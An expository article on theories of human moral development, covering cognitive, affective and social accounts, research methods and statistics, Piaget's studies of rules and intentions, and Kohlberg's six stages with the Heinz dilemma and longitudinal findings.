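# How human moral reasoning develops: cognitive, affective and social theories

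## What theories of moral development try to explain

Moral development is the change, over a lifetime, in how a person judges, feels about and acts on questions of right and wrong. Much of the modern research builds on *The Moral Judgment of the Child*, which the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget published in 1932. The most familiar change happens early in life, when infants who hit and bite their caregivers mostly grow into children who think hitting is wrong. An entry on moral development in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also describes historical change. Many societies that used to allow slavery now forbid it, and young people still take up moral views that their elders reject. A complete theory would explain both how children come to agree with their parents and how moral views change between generations.

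Psychologists have offered three main kinds of explanation of why a four-year-old might judge it wrong to push another child off a swing. On a cognitive theory, she has seen children fall and cry, or has fallen herself, and infers that pushing is wrong because it hurts. On an affective theory, the other child's pain upsets her, and that feeling makes the push seem wrong. On a social theory, she gets the standard from other people, who scolded her for pushing, took turns while she watched, or played with her on the understanding that nobody pushes.

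In general, cognitive theories attribute moral development mainly to the child's reasoning about social experience. Affective theories attribute it mainly to emotion, such as empathy, guilt or disgust. Social theories attribute it mainly to the models a child observes, the sanctions she meets, her cooperation with others, and the norms of her group. A norm is a shared standard of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow.

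The child on the swing is invented, but researchers have put very similar cases to real children. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, more than 100 studies suggest that preschoolers can make moral judgements. Three-year-olds call hitting wrong even when teachers or parents allow it, and they give reasons such as "because it hurts". This gives the cognitive account some support, since a child who merely repeated a prohibition ought to drop it once the adults do. But a child may also say "because it hurts" because her father says so every time he stops her, or because the thought of someone hurt distresses her. All three families of theory can explain the answer, so researchers need evidence about how she came to give it.

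### Judgement, reasoning, emotion and behaviour

Some disagreements in this field arise because theorists are explaining different things. Garrigan, Adlam and Langdon (2018), in *Moral decision-making and moral development*, complain that writers use "moral judgement", "moral reasoning" and "moral cognition" interchangeably and define them differently, so it is worth settling what each term means.

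A moral judgement is an evaluation of an act, person or rule as right, wrong, fair or unfair. Moral reasoning is weighing reasons to reach, defend or revise a moral judgement. The four-year-old does some of it if she considers that the other child got to the swing first but has been on it for a very long time. Moral emotions are feelings about how people treat one another, such as guilt at having pushed someone or sympathy for the child on the ground. Moral behaviour is conduct that follows moral principles. It can include breaking the law, as in Garrigan and colleagues' example of someone whose understanding of fairness leads them to disobey a law that violates a group's rights.

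Children's moral choices do not always match the reasons they give. Baumard, Mascaro and Chevallier (2012) asked preschoolers to divide a large and a small cookie between a child who had done the baking and a child who had been lazy. Many gave the large cookie to the hard worker, but as Killen and Smetana (2015) report in *Origins and Development of Morality*, few mentioned effort, and some offered explanations like "She has a bigger mouth." Those children distributed by merit without giving a moral reason. Either they had the reason and could not put it into words, or something else guided them.

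*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* also describes moral judgement and behaviour as positively but only weakly correlated. It gives a reason to expect this, which is that to act well a person must also notice that the situation is a moral one, prefer the right course to the other things she wants, and persist with it. A theory might therefore fully explain why the four-year-old thinks pushing is wrong without explaining why she pushes. Psychologists call this difference between what people judge right and what they do the judgement–action gap. Behaviour is also a poor guide to judgement, because the same act can come from good or bad intentions, and even helping is not always moral (one can help a friend cheat).

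Moral reasoning also depends on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, which is not in itself moral. Without it, the four-year-old could not tell a push from a stumble, or an attack from a clumsy attempt to make the swing go faster. Theory of mind also affects judgements of fairness. *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy and Early Childhood* (Dahl and Killen, 2018) describes research in which 4- to 6-year-olds had to reward good work at activities that did not fit gender stereotypes, such as boys making dolls. Only the children with a developed theory of mind rewarded the better work.

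### One main cause or several

Almost all theorists accept that children think, feel and learn from others, but cognitive, affective and social theories differ over which of these matters most in moral development. Garrigan and colleagues classify the cognitive and affective positions by what they treat as primary. For Piaget, and later the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral reasoning as a sequence of stages, it was reasoning. For Martin Hoffman, it was empathy. John Gibbs proposed "coprimacy", in which thought and feeling each supply a motive of their own.

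Even the older theories combine more than one of the cognitive, affective and social explanations. Hoffman held that an observer's empathic distress (discomfort at another's suffering) may fade if the observer thinks the victim caused the trouble, which is a judgement that involves reasoning about causes. Piaget emphasised children's reasoning, but he described them reasoning with other children, whose equal standing he thought essential. Killen and Smetana go further and list emotion versus judgement among the "false dichotomies" that the field has moved beyond.

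Most current theories combine several causes, but we can still ask what would happen if one were missing. Would a child who understood that pushing hurts, but felt nothing about it, call it wrong? If no adult ever reacted to a push, would the victim's crying be enough to teach the child that pushing is wrong? On the second question, Dahl (2016) observes in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* that a toddler who falls off a couch learns from the pain, whereas one who hits someone feels no pain and depends on other people's signals to find out that something is wrong. So the experience that cognitive theorists think children reason from is already social, though it is still unclear whether the signal that matters is the victim's cry or the mother's "no".

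The disagreement over reason and emotion may also arise partly because researchers study different age groups. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers who work with children have given reasoning a central role, while leading researchers on infants and on adults have favoured intuition, meaning a judgement that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the steps that led to it. Both could be right about their own participants. An adult's instant reaction to a shove might have started as reasoning, in arguments she had at the age of five, and become automatic over time, as the psychologist Elliot Turiel has suggested. It might equally have been instant all along. Rottman and Young, who lean towards intuition themselves, concede in *Mechanisms of Moral Development* that very little of the research supporting that view used children.

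### Why nativism is a separate question

Nativism is the view that some moral capacities or principles are innate. Theories of moral development do not all treat gut feelings as innate and rules as learned from society, so nativism does not belong only with theories that emphasize emotion.

Rottman and Young defend a nativist account from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who compared the moral mind to a set of taste buds. On this account, babies are born with certain intuitions, and culture adjusts what each one responds to and how strongly. Emotion and social communication both play a large part. Marc Hauser and John Mikhail are also nativists, but they posit an innate "moral grammar", a set of principles that people apply without being able to state them, much as speakers apply the grammar of their language. Michael Tomasello is a social theorist, since he derives morality from cooperation,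 but he traces the capacity to cooperate to human evolution and thinks that children show early forms of morality before anyone formally teaches them. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner also explained morality by the social environment, and he assumed almost nothing innate. He thought that rewards and punishments teach children moral values in the same way as they teach them to ride a bicycle.

Constructivism is the view that children build moral concepts by making sense of their interactions, rather than inheriting or copying them. Most cognitive theorists of development are constructivists. Dahl and Killen argue from this position that we shouldn't have to choose between innate and learned, because every trait develops through genes and environment together. The usual test for innateness is whether a trait appears without relevant experience. Nobody can run that test for morality, because almost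 any social contact is relevant, and people feed, comfort and obstruct a baby from the first day. Dahl and Killen point out that an infant without such experience would not develop at all.

The argument works against the crude form of the question, but contemporary nativists mostly ask a narrower one. Those who credit infants with a "moral core" claim that it needs no explicit teaching and no *specific* experience of being helped or harmed. They accept that social life and general cognitive growth shape later moral development. Whether infants prefer a helper before they could have learned to do so is at least partly an empirical question, even if "innate" is a clumsy word for such a preference.

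Rottman and Young raise a different objection to constructivism. A child can learn that pushing hurts by watching what happens, but she cannot learn in this way that breaking a religious taboo is wrong, since nobody cries when someone breaks it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to derive all of morality from experiences of harm. It does not by itself favour nativism, because a child could learn the taboo from her elders.

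### What each method can show

Interviews are the oldest of the main methods and still the only direct way to study moral reasoning. The researcher asks what was wrong and why, and can follow up to find out, for instance, whether the child sees a rule as moral or as a convention like a dress code. But interviews test language as well as morality. Researchers have found that 2- and 3-year-olds with better language skills also give more advanced moral judgements. Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024) stress in *Development of Moral Cognition* that a seven-year-old who has no answer to "What do you think about social inequalities?" may understand inequality well enough when asked about two children and some stickers. The interviewer also cannot be certain that the reasons a child gives are her actual reasons.

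For this reason, researchers often have children judge short stories, in which they can also change one feature at a time. Rottman and Young describe a study by Zelazo, Helwig and Lau (1996) in which young children heard about an unusual animal that feels pain when someone pets it, and another that enjoys being hit. The children judged the petting wrong and the hitting acceptable. They must have been attending to the effect on the animal, because a learned ban on "hitting" would have led to the opposite answers. Such stories leave out most of what surrounds a real shove, such as who started it, whether the two children are friends, and whether the person judging wants the swing, so a child who judges the story well may do worse at the playground.

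Observation at home or in preschool shows what information is available for children to learn from. For *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1976) sent pairs of investigators into ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California. One investigator recorded each transgression and the responses to it, while the other interviewed a child who had seen it. The preliminary results covered 98 events at four schools, 48 of them moral, such as injuries and losses. A child responded in 82.5 per cent of the moral events. This was nearly always the victim, who often reacted with tears or anger. In 43 of 46 cases, the child interviewed classed the event the same way as the adult judge. Children therefore have access to the information that cognitive theories require, but observation alone cannot establish that they learn from it rather than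 from, say, the teacher's tone of voice.

Researchers need to intervene to find causes, and laboratory tasks let them do so. In these tasks, an adult might drop a pen and be unable to reach it, a puppet might tear up another puppet's drawing, or two children might have to divide sweets they earned together. Dahl and colleagues (2017) found that when parents praised and encouraged infants for helping on one trial, the infants helped more on the next, but only if they were near the start of their second year. This is evidence that encouragement affects helping at that age. Motives are harder to identify. Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2010) found that young children were less willing to help an adult whom they had seen harm someone. The children may have morally disapproved of her, but the researchers acknowledged that they might have been afraid of her.

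To study the first year of life, researchers measure how long infants look at something or which of two puppets they reach for, because infants cannot answer questions or do much in a laboratory. An infant who reaches for the helpful puppet likes it better than the other, but Dahl and Killen note that this does not show that she regards the other as bad. Infants also prefer puppets that share their taste in food. Smetana and colleagues (2018) examined whether preferences are related to explicit judgements by giving 2- to 4-year-olds both a preference task and a simplified interview. The two were related only among the older children. Some of the apparent leap in morality around the age of three may therefore come from the change in method, since researchers stop measuring reaching and start asking questions at about that age.

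Most of these studies compare children of different ages at one moment. A longitudinal study follows the same children over time, so it can show which changes come first. Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012) found that preschoolers who judged transgressions wrong even when an authority permitted them had a more advanced theory of mind six months later. Children with a more advanced theory of mind, in turn, became more flexible in their moral judgements. The natural interpretation is that each influences the other, but the order of events does not prove this, because a third factor, such as language, could contribute to both.

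Cross-cultural studies test whether a pattern holds beyond the place where researchers first found it. This matters in a field that began with Swiss children and then relied heavily on American and German ones. Engelmann and colleagues (2021) had 7-year-olds in Kenya, China and Germany share out resources. Children in all three countries favoured a friend over a neutral peer, which is evidence against the idea that only one society produces this preference. They differed in how much weight they gave to merit, but the comparison alone cannot identify the cause because the countries also differ in schooling, wealth, family life and much else.

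### Effect size, replication and meta-analysis

An effect size is a measure of how big a difference or a relationship is. Confidence that an effect exists at all is another matter, and with enough participants a researcher can be very confident of a trivial effect. For a difference between two groups, a common measure is

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation,

where the standard deviation is, roughly, how far a typical score lies from its group's average. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69 per cent of the higher group score above the lower group's average, so the groups still overlap a great deal. For a relationship between two measures, researchers usually report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no straight-line relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in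 the other. At r = 0.3, that share is 9 per cent. A correlation of that size between moral judgement and behaviour would be worth knowing about, and would leave most of the differences in behaviour unexplained.

Replication means running a study again with new participants to see whether the result holds. It is especially important when samples are small. Suppose that 12 of 16 infants reach for the helpful puppet. If infants chose at random, at least 12 would reach for the helper about four times in a hundred. Many laboratories run such studies, and striking results are easier to publish than dull ones, so chance results like this can end up in print. A failed replication is not conclusive either, because it can also be a fluke, or the new team may have changed something important. The best remedy is for many laboratories to run one agreed procedure, as a large group did in 2025 to test whether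 infants prefer helpers to hinderers.

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many studies, normally giving more weight to the more precise ones. It can detect an effect that single studies are too small to establish, and it can show whether the effect varies with age or method. However, flaws in the evidence also affect the average. It will be too high if researchers don't publish disappointing results, and it will describe only responses to hypothetical stories if every study used them.

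## Piaget on rules, intentions and fairness among peers, from 1932

Interviewing children about right and wrong became a research method largely because of Piaget, who began by studying the game of marbles. The game suited him because older children teach it to younger ones with hardly any help from adults. He asked boys to show him how to play, then asked whether they could invent a new rule and whether it would count as a proper one. The younger boys treated the rules as permanent, although they followed them loosely. The older ones thought the players could change a rule if everyone agreed.

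Piaget, in *The Moral Judgment of the Child*, took these attitudes as signs of two moralities. In heteronomous morality, a rule binds because someone in authority made it, and doing right means doing what the adult wants. In autonomous morality, a person holds herself to a rule because she sees for herself that mutual respect requires it. Textbooks usually present these as two stages, and Kohlberg later built on them to propose a longer sequence. Piaget himself wrote more cautiously of two processes that broadly follow one another without forming definite stages, and he thought that a great many adults still confuse justice with the written law.

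To study intentions, he told children pairs of stories and asked which child was naughtier, and why. The textbook chapter *Moral Judgment* reprints the best-known pair. John, coming in to dinner, opens a door and knocks over a tray of fifteen cups that he could not have known was behind it. Henry climbs on a chair to get at the jam while his mother is out, and breaks one cup. Younger children tended to choose John and older ones Henry. (Later accounts of Piaget's results put the change anywhere between six and nine.)

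Piaget called the younger children's standard objective responsibility. They judged an act by its result, or by whether it broke the letter of a rule, and paid little attention to what the person meant to do. By this standard, a child who says something untrue by mistake has told a lie. Many young children also believed in immanent justice, the idea that nature punishes wrongdoing. In one story, a boy steals apples and then falls into a river when a rotten bridge gives way. Piaget asked children whether the boy would have fallen in if he hadn't stolen anything. More than three-quarters of those under eight believed in such punishment.

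Piaget also asked children about cases where fairness conflicted with authority. Until the age of seven or eight, children mostly called fair whatever an adult ordered, though even they objected when an adult punished someone for something he had not done. Between about eight and eleven, they put equality ahead of both obedience and punishment. Six- and seven-year-olds called hitting back "naughty", though they did it all the time, but ten-year-olds considered it basic justice. From eleven or twelve, children began to allow for circumstances. A younger child might get more than an equal share, or a culprit with an excuse might get a lighter punishment. Piaget called this equity and regarded it as a way of making equality more real.

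### From one-sided respect to cooperation

Piaget thought that heteronomous morality had two causes, one in the child's own thinking and one in how adults treat her. He believed that young children mistake the contents of their minds for features of the world. Until the age of seven or eight, they think of a dream as a picture floating in front of them, and of a name as part of the thing it names. They also don't separate physical laws from moral ones, and may suppose that the sun stays away at night because it is not allowed out. A child who thinks of "don't lie" as this kind of law has little reason to ask about intentions, because physical laws apply whatever a person intends. Piaget called this attitude moral realism.

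Adults then reinforce it by imposing rules about food, baths and bedtimes. A small child cannot see the point of these rules, so she treats them like other facts about how the world works. Fear alone would not make her feel bound by them, and Piaget thought it would lead to open war. But she loves her parents and looks up to them, and this one-sided respect turns their commands into duties. It also leads her to accept punishment. Her disobedience has disturbed the relationship, and the pain seems to repair it, an idea Piaget called expiation.

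After a while the child starts to generalise and may decide that lying is wrong even when nobody punishes it. Piaget considered this only half of autonomy, because she still thinks the rule comes from outside her.

The rest of moral development comes from cooperation, at first mainly with other children. Equals cannot simply give each other orders, so they quarrel, argue and make up, which requires them to keep comparing their own point of view with someone else's. Piaget argues that this is how children come to care about intentions. They also discover that sympathy and mutual respect depend on telling the truth, which gives them a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on their parents. Their idea of punishment changes too. They exclude a cheat from the game, or take back the marbles he won, to restore equality, whether or not he suffers.

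The last step goes beyond tit for tat. A child used to returning blow for blow may notice that this could go on forever, and one ten-year-old preferred forgiveness because "there is no end" to revenge. Piaget thought that exchange could in this way lead children to the ideal of treating others as they would like to be treated. His account is thoroughly constructivist. He did see early impulses that children could build on, such as jealousy in babies of eight to twelve months and one-year-olds handing their toys to another child. But he thought that selfishness and sympathy alternate until children have a shared rule to live by.

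The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that judgements change with age. Piaget admitted he had no systematic study of how parents behave. He drew on memoirs, psychoanalysis and watching families on Sunday evening trains, where parents piled up orders and waited to catch their children out. Some later findings in the textbook chapter fit his account. Punitive parents tend to have children with less mature moral reasoning, although a difficult child might provoke more punishment. Children who are good at logical tasks and at taking another person's perspective tend to make more advanced moral judgements.

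However, the chapter, citing Lickona (1976), reports little evidence that contact with peers alone stimulates moral development. The quality of the contact probably matters more, especially whether the children cooperate. Piaget could accept this fairly easily, since he had noticed that older children can dominate younger ones much as adults do, and he thought that an adult who treats a child as an equal partner has an enormous influence. So "children learn morality from their peers" is a poor summary of his theory.

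### Piaget's answer to Durkheim

Piaget was partly answering the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, for whom morality was the authority of society over the individual. In *Education and Sociology* (1922), Durkheim defined education as the influence of adult generations on those not yet ready for social life. He argued that it develops the physical, intellectual and moral qualities that society demands of the child, and that without it people would have too little in common for a society to exist. For Durkheim, morality was more than obedience. It included autonomy of the will as well as discipline and self-denial, but by autonomy he meant understanding why the rules society sets are necessary and accepting them willingly.

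Piaget accepted that children do not inherit moral rules biologically, and that people transmit them by putting pressure on one another. But he objected that "society" covers two very different relationships: constraint, in which one side commands and the other obeys, and free agreement between equals. He argued that constraint can teach duty but cannot by itself teach justice, because justice depends on such agreement, and an adult who orders a child to be fair is still giving an order.

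He supported this with one of Durkheim's own ideas, organic solidarity, the bond between people who depend on each other because they play different parts. Groups of ten- to twelve-year-olds had leaders, referees and rules against lying to one another, and they cared most about equality. Groups of five- to seven-year-olds had little organisation, and their members copied each other and deferred to their elders.

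This comparison does not settle the question, because ten-year-olds differ from six-year-olds in many other ways. Part of Piaget's argument is also conceptual: if justice by definition requires free consent, authority cannot produce it, whatever psychologists observe. A follower of Durkheim could reply that children learn from adults to value equality and apply this later, when they run their own games. Social learning theorists raised a related challenge in the 1960s with an experiment in which adult models changed children's judgements of Piaget's stories.

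### Separating intention from damage

The story of the cups has a serious flaw. John means well and does a lot of damage, while Henry misbehaves and does only a little, so intention and damage vary together. A child who says John is naughtier may understand that he meant no harm and still think that breaking fifteen cups matters more. To find out whether she uses intentions at all, a researcher has to keep the damage the same and change the intention, or the other way round.

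Henry doesn't mean to break anything either; he is trying to get the jam. Both breakages are accidents, so the child has to see that a bad purpose makes one of them worse, which is a subtler point than telling an accident from deliberate harm. The *Moral Judgment* chapter suggests that young children probably concentrated on the number of broken cups because it is very easy to notice. It reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren recognised bad intentions more often when researchers used filmed scenes that made the intentions obvious. Pellizzoni, Siegal and Surian (2009) found that many 4- and 5-year-olds did not think a person had caused harm "on purpose" once they were told explicitly that she could not have foreseen it.

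Studies of helping separate intention from outcome more clearly. The three-year-olds whom Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello tested were also less willing to help an adult who had tried to hurt someone and failed, but they helped one who had caused harm by accident as much as one who had behaved neutrally. Even if fear explains their reluctance, they were responding to what the adult had tried to do, since she had done no damage. Dunfield and Kuhlmeier (2010) similarly found that 21-month-olds were more likely to help an adult who had tried and failed to get them a toy than one who had been unwilling to, although they got no toy in either case.

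Piaget therefore underestimated young children, but the change he described still appeared when researchers improved his methods. According to *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* (2016), later studies confirmed that children move from judging by outcomes to judging by intentions, mostly in the late preschool years, although simpler tasks show that three-year-olds can take intentions into account. According to the textbook chapter, children in many countries give more weight to motives and intentions as they grow older.

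### Do moral concepts change, or only the ability to apply them?

One explanation is that children revise their idea of what makes an act wrong. Fair and Fasko (2025), in *Intelligence and Moral Development*, quote a recent version from the psychologist Andrew Shtulman, who says one of the principles children have to learn is that bad outcomes do not always come from wrongdoing. The rival explanation is that children already have this idea but often fail to apply it, because they must work out what the other person knew, keep it in mind, and hold back their reaction to the harm.

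Excusing John takes theory of mind, because the child has to grasp that he did not know about the cups. Psychologists often test this ability with a false-belief task, in which someone holds a belief that the child knows to be untrue. Killen and colleagues (2011) put such a task inside a moral story, in which a child helping to tidy up throws away a paper bag without knowing that it contains a classmate's cupcake. Participants who missed the helper's false belief were more likely to think that the helper meant harm, and more willing to accept a punishment. Their moral principles may have been ordinary, since they condemned what they took to be a deliberate act, as an adult would. But the finding is a correlation, and children who understand false beliefs also tend to be older and better with language.

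Cushman and colleagues (2013) told children aged four to eight about accidents and failed attempts to do harm, then asked whether the character was naughty and whether he deserved punishment. Older children relied more on intentions, but this change appeared in their judgements of naughtiness before it affected punishment. This delay is harder to explain by theory of mind alone. The character knew the same things whichever question the researcher asked, so if children were only getting better at reading minds, we would expect both answers to change together. Cushman and colleagues proposed that people judge wrongness by mental states and punishment partly by outcomes, and that as children develop, the first judgement comes to limit the second. Adults retain some of this split. Most of us would punish a reckless driver who kills someone more severely than an equally reckless one who gets home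 safely.

The main evidence for processing limits is that children do better when researchers make the task easier. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* (2016) reviews studies in which children aged three to five distinguished intentional from accidental harm, depending on how explicit the person's mental state was and how much the outcome stood out. A clearer story should not help a child who lacks the concept. The review infers that younger children have limited theory of mind and inhibitory control (the ability to hold back a first response), but it calls this support indirect. Making a story clearer does not isolate either ability.

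A training experiment tested this more directly. *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* (2016) was based on the hypothesis that 5- to 8-year-olds react immediately to whoever caused the suffering, and cannot override that reaction when the person is innocent. The children judged people in videos who varied in whether they caused harm and whether they meant to. Some then practised analysing intentions, others did the same but were also warned against their first reaction, and a third group had a different training to control for the effect of taking the test twice. Only the children who had been warned not to focus too much on the consequences of an accident later judged mainly by intention. A short training session is unlikely to have given them a new moral concept, so this favours the processing account. However, the warning also hinted at which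 answer the adults wanted, so Piaget's view that young children defer to adults could also explain the result.

Together, these studies make it hard to claim that preschoolers have no idea that intentions matter, but they are much less decisive about how much children think intentions should matter. A child can know exactly what John knew and still feel that someone should be held responsible for fifteen broken cups. A better memory or more self-control would not tell her how much the damage should count, because that is a moral question.

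Infant studies provide a further argument for the processing account. Some suggest that infants already evaluate people by their intentions, and *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* (2019) notes that development might then be U-shaped, with preschoolers at the bottom. It would be strange for children to acquire a moral concept, lose it and acquire it again. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* therefore argues that moral competence is continuous and that immature processing skills cause the dip. But this argument depends on the infant evidence. If a baby's preference for one puppet over another is not a moral evaluation, there is no evidence for the early high point, and development looks much more like the single shift that Piaget described.

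## Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, from 1958

The last change Piaget described in children's ideas of fairness comes at eleven or twelve. But he thought logical thinking keeps developing until at least sixteen, so moral reasoning might well do the same. Lawrence Kohlberg, then a graduate student at the University of Chicago, tested this for his 1958 dissertation by interviewing boys aged 10, 13 and 16. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, puts the core sample at 72 boys from middle- and lower-class families, while Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, count 84. Kohlberg eventually sorted the boys' reasoning into six stages at three levels. People at each stage have a different idea of what makes an act right.

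| Level | Stage | An act is right if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | obeys the authorities and so avoids punishment |
| Preconventional | 2 | serves one's own interests, often through a fair exchange |
| Conventional | 3 | is what a good son, wife or friend would do, from kind motives |
| Conventional | 4 | fulfils one's duties and keeps society working |
| Postconventional | 5 | respects basic rights and the rules that free people would agree on |
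| Postconventional | 6 | follows principles of justice that give everyone equal respect |

The stages differ in whose point of view a person can take. A child at stage 1 does not realise that other people's interests may differ from her own. At stage 2 she realises this and concludes that everyone may look after their own interests and make deals. At stage 3 she can look at a relationship as a third person would, so trust and loyalty start to matter for their own sake. Stage 3 reasoning works well among people who know each other but gives little guidance about strangers. At stage 4 she asks what would happen to society if everyone acted as she did.

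Someone at stage 5 recognizes that a totalitarian society can run smoothly, so she asks which rights any society ought to protect and how its members could change an unfair law. Someone at stage 6 sees that a majority can vote for a law that harms a minority, so she judges even democratic decisions by some principle of justice.

Kohlberg uses "conventional" to describe people who reason as members of a family or society and accept its expectations as their standard. The term covers much more than conventions like dress codes.

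### What people say about Heinz

Kohlberg's best-known dilemma is about a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist in their town has discovered a drug that might save her, and he charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Heinz can borrow only about half the price. The druggist refuses to sell the drug for less or to let him pay later, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals it. Should he have done that?

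People at the same stage can give either answer. Crain quotes one boy who argued both ways. The boy said Heinz might steal the drug because he might have children and need someone at home to look after them, but maybe he shouldn't, because he might go to prison for longer than he could stand. Both arguments belong to stage 2, since in each the right thing to do is whatever suits Heinz.

People at different stages can also make the same choice. Children at stage 1 usually say Heinz was wrong because stealing is against the law. If the interviewer asks what is bad about that, they say he will be punished. Many people at stage 4 also say Heinz was wrong because he broke the law, but they can explain what laws are for. One person admitted he might sound like a law-and-order politician, but thought there would be chaos if everyone acted on their own beliefs about right and wrong.

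The reasons for stealing the drug change in a similar way. At stage 3, people say that Heinz is a good man who loves his wife and that the druggist is greedy. A young man at stage 5 said that life matters more than property and that Heinz should therefore save even a stranger. He also thought the judge should punish Heinz, but lightly.

Kohlberg wanted to classify people's reasoning and leave the choice open, but by stage 6 there is only one right answer. At that stage, everyone involved is supposed to consider the case without knowing whether they will turn out to be Heinz, his wife or the druggist, a test Kohlberg took from the philosopher John Rawls. Kohlberg thought that even the druggist would then agree that the wife must be saved.

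### Scoring the Moral Judgment Interview

The interviewer asks the person for a decision about Heinz and the reasons for it, then asks further questions, such as whether Heinz violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give him. The interviewer also presents other dilemmas to get a larger sample of the person's reasoning.

In the final version of the scoring system developed by Kohlberg's group, a scorer then sorts the reasons in the transcript by the value they support, which for Heinz is either life or law, and matches each one to examples in a long manual. These matches yield an overall stage and a weighted average, which runs from 100 for someone who reasons entirely at stage 1 to 500 for someone entirely at stage 5. A person with two-thirds of the weight at stage 3 and the rest at stage 4 would score about 333.

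Scorers cannot assign a stage by vocabulary, because people at stages 4 and 5 both talk about a "right to life". At stage 4 the right depends on an authority such as the Bible, while at stage 5 the speaker tries to work out why any society should recognise it. Scorers can disagree about such answers, so a second scorer normally rates some of the interviews independently. Kohlberg found high agreement between scorers.

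Good agreement between scorers shows that they apply the manual in the same way, but it does not remove the usual weaknesses of interviews. These weaknesses matter a good deal here because the method relies heavily on how people justify their judgements, as Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011) observe in a review of research on culture and moral thinking.

### The four claims

Kohlberg borrowed his standards for a true stage from Piaget. It is fairly obvious that the stages differ in kind, since obeying the authorities and doing whatever suits you are different ideas. He also made four claims that could more easily turn out to be false:

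- Each stage is a structured whole, so a person reasons in much the same way about theft, promises and punishment.
- The order is fixed. People may stop at any stage, but they do not skip one or go back.
- Later stages incorporate earlier ones. Someone at stage 4 still understands that Heinz meant well, but gives this less weight than the effect on society if everybody with good motives stole.
- The sequence is universal, although cultures differ in what they teach.

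These claims depend on each other. Kohlberg did not think the order of the stages was set by our genes, so he needed another reason why it should be the same for everyone. He argued that each stage solves problems that the one before it could not.

### What moves a person to the next stage

Kohlberg also doubted that adults teach the stages, because parents and teachers seem unlikely to present each one systematically at the right moment. Like Piaget, he was a constructivist, and he thought people reach a new stage by working on moral problems that they handle badly with their current way of thinking.

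Crain illustrates this with an imaginary argument about a new law. A man says that everyone should obey it because society depends on laws. A woman replies that Nazi Germany was well organised too. Her counterexample to his belief creates what psychologists call cognitive conflict. He can ignore the problem or start to ask what makes a society's laws worth obeying, which would take him towards stage 5.

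Arguments of this kind also give people practice in perspective-taking, or seeing a situation as someone else sees it. There is some evidence that moral reasoning depends on this ability. Children seem to reach stage 2 only after they have made equivalent progress in logical and social thinking. But a child may be clever and socially perceptive and still reason about morality at an early stage.

If people can use only arguments slightly beyond their own, hearing reasoning one stage higher should help them most. Elliot Turiel tested this in 1966. He identified each boy's stage, exposed him to arguments one stage below, one stage above or two stages above it, and interviewed him again later. The arguments one stage above had the most influence, as Kohlberg's theory predicted. But according to Crain, the change was slight, which Kohlberg might have expected because the boys had only listened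 to an adult and had not worked anything out for themselves.

Moshe Blatt, another of Kohlberg's students, held 12 weekly discussions of moral dilemmas with a class of sixth-graders. He let them argue and encouraged arguments one stage above those of most of the class. In one dilemma, a Mr Jones takes a stranger's car by force to get his badly injured son to hospital. One student thought the stranger could be charged with murder for refusing to lend the car. Another pointed out that the stranger had broken no law. The first student accepted this but still felt that the stranger had done wrong, though he couldn't explain how.

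Over half the class moved up a full stage. When Blatt and others repeated the programme, the gains were usually a third of a stage or less, though still larger than in groups without discussions. So discussion probably does help, but much less than the first result suggested. The reason it helps is harder to identify, because the children met opposing views, had to consider other people's positions and heard higher-stage arguments all at once. Blatt also gave some direct instruction, ending the argument about Mr Jones by telling the Sunday school class that the stranger had broken God's law.

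Kohlberg later gave instruction a bigger role. He had first sided with Piaget against Durkheim, and dismissed the teaching of honesty and similar traits as a "bag of virtues". By 1978, as Snarey and Samuelson recount, he accepted that teachers should advocate values, provided that students shared in making the rules. He and his colleagues set up a democratic group in a high school. Its members at first regarded a theft as the victim's bad luck, but after a year they regarded it as a breach of trust that concerned them all. Kohlberg's colleagues described this as a move from stage 2 to stage 3 in the norms of the group. The change is difficult to explain by each student's private reasoning alone, and Kohlberg no longer tried to explain it that way.

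### Following the same boys for twenty years

The original interviews compared boys of different ages, so only a longitudinal study could test whether the order of the stages was fixed. The first two longitudinal studies, published in 1969 and 1973, disappointed Kohlberg. Most participants stayed at the same stage or moved up one, but some appeared to skip a stage and others went backwards.

Kohlberg blamed his first scoring manual. He thought it paid too much attention to what people concluded and too little to how they reasoned, so he and his colleagues wrote a new one and changed some of the stage definitions. *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1983) used the new manual to score interviews with 58 boys from the original sample, held every three or four years over 20 years. The team used seven of the boys to develop the manual and the other 51 to test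 the order of the stages.

Crain reports that none of the 51 skipped a stage and that about 6 per cent showed signs of regression. Four other longitudinal studies of the time had similar results, although regression was as high as 15 per cent in two of them.

The new scoring also made development look much slower. Stage 4 was dominant by age 16 under the old manual, but under the new one it did not become dominant until the men were in their twenties and thirties. Stage 5 appeared only in the mid-twenties and never became common. In a textbook graph of the same data, Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, stages 1 and 2 fall sharply in early adolescence, stage 3 rises and then declines, and stage 4 increases throughout.

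Suspicion is reasonable when a researcher gets an unwelcome result, rewrites the measure and then gets a welcome one. The team partly addressed this concern by developing the manual from seven boys' interviews and testing it on the other 51 boys, so they could not simply fit it to the interviews that tested it. The other longitudinal studies also reduce the concern. However, interviews three or four years apart would miss a regression that lasted only a year or two. All 58 participants were also male, which became important when Carol Gilligan accused the theory of neglecting how women reason.

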